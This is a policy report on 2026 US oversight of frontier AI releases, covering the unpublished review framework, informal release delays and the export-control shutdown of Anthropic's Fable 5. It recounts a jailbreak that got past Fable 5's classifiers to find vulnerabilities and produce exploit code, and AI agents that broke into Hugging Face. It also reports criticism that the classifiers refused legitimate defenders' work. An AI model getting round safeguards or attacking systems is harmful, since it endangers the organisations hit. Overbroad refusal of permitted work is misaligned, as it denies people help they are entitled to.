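On 5 June the White House followed the order with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the defence and intelligence agencies. Its policy, as quoted by Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul Weiss, is to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". Defense One describes a June directive, apparently the same document, that told the agencies to form close partnerships with industry, give their staff the most advanced models without delay, and buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

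NSPM-11 reportedly added no step to the thirty-day review, but it gave the agency that decides which models are dangerous a second reason to want early access to them, so that it can use them.

On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was talking extensively with the leading developers, but didn't name them or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model. As Defense One points out, "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or receive one for security testing.

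The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Its staff were testing the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience should make the NSA a good judge of what a model could do for an attacker. But the agency also benefits from a period in which it has a powerful hacking tool and other countries don't, which gives it an interest in the timing of a release that a civilian tester would not have.

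Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI in civilian hands, argues that people should be able to see and question that oversight. But the NSA does some of its AI work in public. On 16 October, its new Super Intelligence Security Center joined CAISSI and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents go beyond their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

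### Who saw the framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework had been complete by the deadline but wouldn't describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the official said "many more" companies were involved.

On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Nolan also reported that the companies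 at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Neither report gives a detailed list of which companies agreed to what.

Companies that weren't invited learned about the framework from the press. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. This is a practical problem because the scheme is voluntary and can only review models that companies submit.

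### What the framework reportedly covers

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. Politico's sources also expected it to cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones.

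This description differs from the order, under which hacking ability is the only test. A model that trailed the leaders in most subjects but was exceptionally good at breaking into computers would qualify under the order if it passed the NSA's threshold, but it might not count as state-of-the-art under the framework as reported. People outside the process can't tell how officials would handle such a case.

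Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models in nearly final form. Testing a nearly final model makes the results a better guide to the released version, but leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find. The company's own staff may also have used the model for weeks before the government sees it.

The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI model. A review that begins just before launch would come too late for such an incident. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants the government to require disclosure of any system that reaches the state of the art under the order's classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.

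Another reported term may address part of this problem. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios didn't specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. The framework would then restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which the order itself doesn't mention. But the order does call for protection against insider risk when the government gets access, so the restriction might apply to government employees instead. Restricting the developer's staff would hinder its work, since engineers often use their newest model to build the next one, while restricting government employees would mostly protect the developer's secrets.

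Axios also reported that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked, and the UK didn't reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Whether foreign governments are included matters particularly to the UK, because UK AISI often tests American models before release.

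### Why open-weight models are outside it

The order's text does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

On the day of the White House meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI. He called it vital to start-ups and developers who couldn't otherwise get advanced systems. He also rejected conventional regulation, which he thought would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He preferred a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government share information and respond quickly to problems.

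One practical argument for the exclusion is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and expected any limits on Chinese models to come through rules on access and government purchasing. American testers can also download a Chinese model once it is released, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. Covering open-weight models would therefore add work only for American developers, whom the administration wants to help.

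This is a reasonable explanation for leaving out Chinese models, but a weaker one for American models. Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. The best American models are mostly closed now, which limits the immediate danger. But if an American company trained an open-weight model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview, the framework as reported would provide no way for the government to review it.

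Some open-weight developers are uneasy about the exclusion. They told Nolan that customers might see closed models as "government-approved" and avoid open-weight ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected the exclusion to help Chinese open-source companies instead. Both predictions had little evidence behind them in August, when the framework was days old.

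### The case for and against secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. Explaining why the framework was not published, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials gave no fuller reason. According to Semafor, they told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

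A column in Semafor made the best case for secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so the review's real value is giving the government a head start in using and defending against new capabilities. A government would naturally keep such preparation private. If this is right, the public should not take a completed review as assurance that a model is safe.

Critics with differing views on regulation have pressed for publication. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing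 regime".

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some details of the benchmark should stay classified. It proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation, the standard of evidence, and the procedure by which the NSA Director decides. Publishing this information would let a smaller company judge whether to come forward, and let Congress check whether officials treat competitors alike. It would not give an attacker a usable technique or let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

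The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the secrecy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as unpublished on 13 October. One of its unresolved questions was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Models released since August

There is little public evidence that the government has used the thirty-day review. Companies worked with the government on several releases before the review's framework was final, but these were separate arrangements. OpenAI worked closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. On 27 August, Defense One noted that Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted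 a model.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September. A full thirty days of government access would have had to start by early August, at about the time officials were briefing companies on the framework. This was possible, but no confirmed account shows that it happened. UK AISI's tests of the model before its public release aren't evidence of the thirty-day review, because a British test doesn't require an American designation. A test by CAISI wouldn't be evidence either, because CAISI has its own agreements with developers.

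The same uncertainty applies to later models.

| Model | Developer | Confirmed to have gone through the thirty-day review? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No confirmation |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | No confirmation |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No confirmation |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No confirmation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | No confirmation |

These models may have gone through the review even though no one has confirmed it. The order doesn't require a company to announce that it took part, or the NSA to announce that it has designated a model, so a developer could complete the review or decline it without the public knowing.

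Delays in this period aren't reliable evidence of a review either. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, but Amodei presented this as the company's own decision to strengthen security and safety first. The company did not yet have a finished model to submit.

By December the administration was giving more public attention to the accord, a separate voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed in September. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for it, including a 31 December deadline for each company to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes these commitments in some detail but doesn't mention the thirty-day review.

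## Informal requests to hold back a release

Before the thirty-day framework existed, the White House influenced two releases through informal requests. In April 2026 officials objected to Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, and in June they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials need no statute to explain the government's concern and ask a company to wait or to give the model to fewer people. The company decides whether to agree.

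### The objection to wider access to Mythos Preview

By late April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an anonymous administration official confirmed on 29 April that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dispute.

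Officials gave two reasons, security and computing power. The security concern had some basis, because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Each added organisation would also create more accounts to protect.

The White House worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the additional companies without degrading the government's own use of the model. The NSA was already a user, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks was among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. New supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add capacity.

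This second reason has little to do with misuse. If officials keep a hacking tool from a hospital or a water company so that the NSA gets better service, they protect the government's position as a customer and deny those organizations a chance to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also denied that it was short of compute. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing additional users with the government. Neither side gave figures, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

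The expansion went ahead nearly five weeks later and was about twice the size of the one officials had opposed. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The expansion brought the total number of organisations to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

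The announcement didn't mention the April objection, and Anthropic declined to name the new members, so it's unclear whether the original 70 were among them. A negotiated compromise seems the most likely explanation, but Anthropic may also have found more computing power, or officials may have dropped their objection. It's also unclear how much of the five weeks was delay, because that depends on when Anthropic had planned to add the 70.

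### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch and had shown officials what it could do. ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President on science, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. However, Kevin Hassett said that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April by agreement with officials. If he was right, the request to OpenAI may not have been the first.

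The government's reason, according to one unnamed source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials wanted to be sure that a company releasing such a model had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete one by itself, so OpenAI placed it below "critical" on its own scale of cyber risk.

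On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would begin with a limited preview because the government had asked it to. The same day he discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Lutnick warned against releasing the model to the public without approval, but Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that he advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. If Gizmodo's account is right, Lutnick objected to a limited launch that two White House offices had requested.

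The Information reported that Altman wrote in a memo on Thursday that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The preview opened on Friday 26 June to about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share how the White House was making its decisions, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, so it is unclear whether they knew.

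In its public announcement, OpenAI used milder language than Altman had with staff, saying only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. That could mean OpenAI only notified officials, whereas approval of each customer would give them a veto. It is not clear from either account whether officials turned anyone down.

OpenAI also objected in the announcement to making the arrangement a "long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders and partners abroad. It said it was accepting a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and a repeatable process for later models. Anthropic's earlier estimate lends some support to the point about defenders. It found that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced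 cyber tools.

### Clearance or advice

CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release that Thursday. Axios reported on 8 July, citing a source, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light".

A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies. The official cited the June order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing and described all testing and meetings as voluntary. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

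Both sides may be right in a narrow sense. The June order didn't give officials the power to grant permission, so OpenAI didn't formally receive it. But a company that waits until officials are satisfied is, in practice, giving them a say over its launch date.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he didn't describe them. The request may well have led to better safeguards, but it's hard to know how much it contributed, because OpenAI had its own reasons for caution and planned to continue testing during the preview. The company partly attributed the phased release to its uncertainty about what its benchmarks could miss. Still, Altman had announced the limited preview as "bad news", so he evidently didn't regard it as the company's own choice.

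### Why companies comply

OpenAI said it complied because cooperating was the surest way to reach a wide release soon. This is the best-documented reason, and Altman reportedly told employees the same thing, which makes the public account more credible. But OpenAI's explanation leaves unclear why a request with no legal force would prevent a wide release.

OpenAI may plausibly have agreed to the preview because it feared a formal order. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had taken them offline for everyone. That dispute was still unresolved when OpenAI agreed. Officials had reportedly given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models before facing licensing restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Lutnick, who had signed the directive,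 also spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6. A preview lasting a couple of weeks would have looked less harmful to OpenAI than an open-ended shutdown.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to all future frontier models. This is a reasonable inference, but the published accounts don't show Lutnick or anyone else threatening OpenAI with export controls. The threat doesn't explain Anthropic's conduct in April, six weeks before the directive. It also can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company began working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, though it might explain why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval, which it plainly disliked.

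Anthropic had a different reason to avoid a dispute with the government in April. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the label. Axios reported on the draft in the same week as the objection to wider Mythos Preview access. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, warned that regulating by contract gives the agency negotiating the contract a huge amount of power.

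The reports show that the two sets of talks overlapped, but they don't describe officials offering government business in return for restraint, so a link between the talks is only an inference. Anthropic also had bargaining power because agencies wanted Mythos Preview. That may have helped it add 150 organisations in June after officials had opposed adding 70.

Reputation probably matters too, although the evidence is weaker. If a company ignored a security warning and criminals then used its model in a serious attack, customers and members of Congress would ask why it hadn't waited. OpenAI was also considering a stock market listing. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. But a forced withdrawal once customers depended on the model would presumably have worried investors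 more than a short delay. OpenAI didn't mention its reputation or the listing when it explained its decision.

A company may comply with an informal request because it agrees with the officials, so compliance doesn't prove that they pressured it. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview under its own policy of giving defenders a head start, and it might have accepted some advice about new users even from a government with no power over it.

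### What a request leaves out

Requests have advantages over orders because officials can make and drop a request quickly, and the company can propose a less damaging alternative. For example, GPT-5.6 remained available to its preview partners, while the export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its models from all customers. Jordan Rae Kelly, the former Trump cyber official, told CyberScoop that older government procedures for weighing software flaws, which could take weeks, no longer work when models find flaws in seconds.

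Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a published standard to meet. The term "Mythos-like" compares a model with another company's product, and officials didn't explain how similar a model had to be to count. The classified threshold required by the June order was not due until August. OpenAI kept its changes private, so other developers couldn't learn from them what would satisfy the government. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, supports clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Publishing criteria would also have a drawback. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that companies might tune their models to the tests.

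It was also unclear whose agreement a company needed. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. The White House said the two were working closely together. A developer risks satisfying one office and then hearing from another, as OpenAI apparently did when Lutnick called.

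An informal request doesn't need a deadline, and the GPT-5.6 preview had no fixed end date. Altman had hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" later, and that is what happened. If officials had wanted another month, OpenAI could only have argued with them or risked releasing the model anyway.

Most of what the public knows about the two requests comes from unnamed sources, a leaked memo and the companies' own statements. There is no public written record of what officials asked for, their reasons or any conditions they set, so OpenAI and the White House can still disagree about whether there was an approval.

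The lack of a formal decision also makes an appeal difficult. A company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge in court, and officials can reply that it made its own choice. Customers who wanted early access to GPT-5.6 were in an even weaker position because they had no published reasons to contest and might not have known whether OpenAI or the government had left them out. In October, Anthropic argued in a letter to California's governor that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* also describes a proposal by US senators that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court.

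OpenAI had accepted the limited preview as a temporary step until the framework was ready. Officials finished the framework in August but continued to make separate requests. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the United States had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House reportedly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

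## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, officials informally asked Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic kept them online, and late that afternoon the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access without a licence. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

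### The launch and the warning

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, and a wide margin of probably harmless ones. Many users complained that the classifiers were too broad.

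The government knew the launch was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given officials the launch date several times and they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had "explicit approval", a stronger claim that no published document supports.

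Anthropic and the security agencies already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios that, about two weeks before the order, it had threatened export controls over such a case. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer without being threatened. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

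Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported the finding to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

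Herrera and Nolan based this account on people familiar with Amazon. A Politico source, cited by Nolan, said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but what they had found is not public.

### The ultimatum and the letter

Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national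 security threat", and provided no further details. The letter arrived almost three hours after that deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, so the two sides had more than 90 minutes to talk.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated activity. Anthropic needed a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he relied on a 2018 export-control statute and a regulation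 on foreign military intelligence, and that an Anthropic customer soon sued, arguing that he had exceeded his authority.

Reporters who saw the letter differed on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why they were necessary. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both reports could be right if he named the risk without giving evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specifics.

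Fable 5 went offline at about 10 pm. The public had had it for less than four days.

### How an order about foreigners became a global shutdown

Lutnick's order left Americans free to use the models, but it applied to everyone abroad, to foreign nationals living in the United States, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. It reached foreigners inside the United States because export law treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export, called a "deemed export."

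Blocking connections from abroad, as Anthropic already did for China, would not have been enough, because a user's location doesn't reveal their nationality. A French engineer working in Chicago would still have had access, and every such user would have exposed Anthropic to penalties. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to check identity documents for hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

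Albergotti (2026) wrote in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. This is true only in the sense that nobody had ordered it to cut off Americans, since the company had no practical way to keep serving them lawfully that night. By Anthropic's account, officials had demanded at 1 pm that both models be taken offline for everyone, and the shutdown met that demand. The published accounts don't show whether Lutnick expected this result when he signed the letter. The shutdown prompted calls abroad for AI systems that Washington could not switch off.

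Amazon's finding doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Only selected partners could use that model, and it had fewer safeguards to bypass. The earlier argument over foreign partners is a more likely reason.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

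Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first (Mayer Brown incorrectly says one week). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use the model again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

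The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, Anthropic could give its foreign employees Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which it had built for the public. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted classifiers.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows CAISI's view only through Anthropic.

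On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
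| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement ends for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends for all others |
| 1 July | Back for the public | Open to approved US organisations |

According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations even after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic separately offered designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with dedicated computing power and Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.

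The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also quotes Lutnick's post on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The White House later denied, when discussing GPT-5.6, that releases need permission. That denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's word "approve", although Anthropic was under a formal order and OpenAI was not.

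### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The administration's public case came mainly from David Sacks, who was still advising the White House. He wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety," he wrote. Some critics suspected that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem as "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

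Anthropic's statement that night supports part of Sacks's account. The company called the order a misunderstanding, defended its safeguards and announced no repair. But Anthropic could refuse to withdraw the model and still be willing to repair its safeguards. It announced the new classifier 18 days later, so a repair within 90 minutes was probably unrealistic. Anthropic had to decide that afternoon whether to take Fable 5 offline in the meantime, and it evidently thought the finding was too minor to justify that.

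Some officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. The charge is weak because the order's voluntary review did not exist yet.

A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House had also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report doesn't identify the group or explain how officials learned of it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the suspicion was well founded, it would justify much more urgency than Amazon's finding alone, but no public evidence supports it.

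Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official account when he testified to a House committee in July. Asked about Jassy's reported warning, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was CAISI's responsibility, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to.

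Kessler's testimony is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards. CAISI might have considered them strong but still inadequate for such a capable model, or it might have formed its favorable opinion only after the order. Outsiders can't tell which explanation, if either, is correct without a published evaluation.

### How serious the jailbreak was

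Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no new capability. It reported that, in its tests on the same material, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Requests blocked by Fable 5's new classifier go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the classifier does very little to limit what attackers can do.

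These were Anthropic's own tests, and its account changed somewhat. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Anthropic also placed the finding among tasks that Fable 5 blocks purely out of caution, but its explanation of the classifiers lists finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request. Officials therefore had some reason to say that the safeguards had failed at something they were meant to do.

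The best outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the research. She considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work and the order "heavy-handed and hasty". Anthropic had given her the research paper, but she said it wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

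Moussouris also predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, but the extra refusals suggest she was right about the effect on defenders. After Fable 5 returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number later passed 100. They argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signers' knowledge of what other models could do is more relevant than their number, which is weaker evidence about this jailbreak than it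 looks because Moussouris, who also signed, noted that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

On 26 June, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the severity "remains contested". On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about Amazon's finding. The other companies' reports and any intelligence about China could change that judgement, but the government hasn't published either.

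### What each side counted as enough evidence

Officials and Anthropic also applied different tests. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market didn't threaten national security because they were less capable than Mythos. Officials were therefore most concerned with whether a model matched Mythos's capabilities and whether someone could get past its safeguards. They didn't require proof that the jailbreak had unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities or that anyone had used it in an attack.

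The rationale for this caution is that Anthropic itself had said a model with these abilities was too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using them. A small failure in those safeguards could help someone find a larger one, which the government might discover only after an attack. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had supplied the government's reasoning by describing its own product as a weapon.

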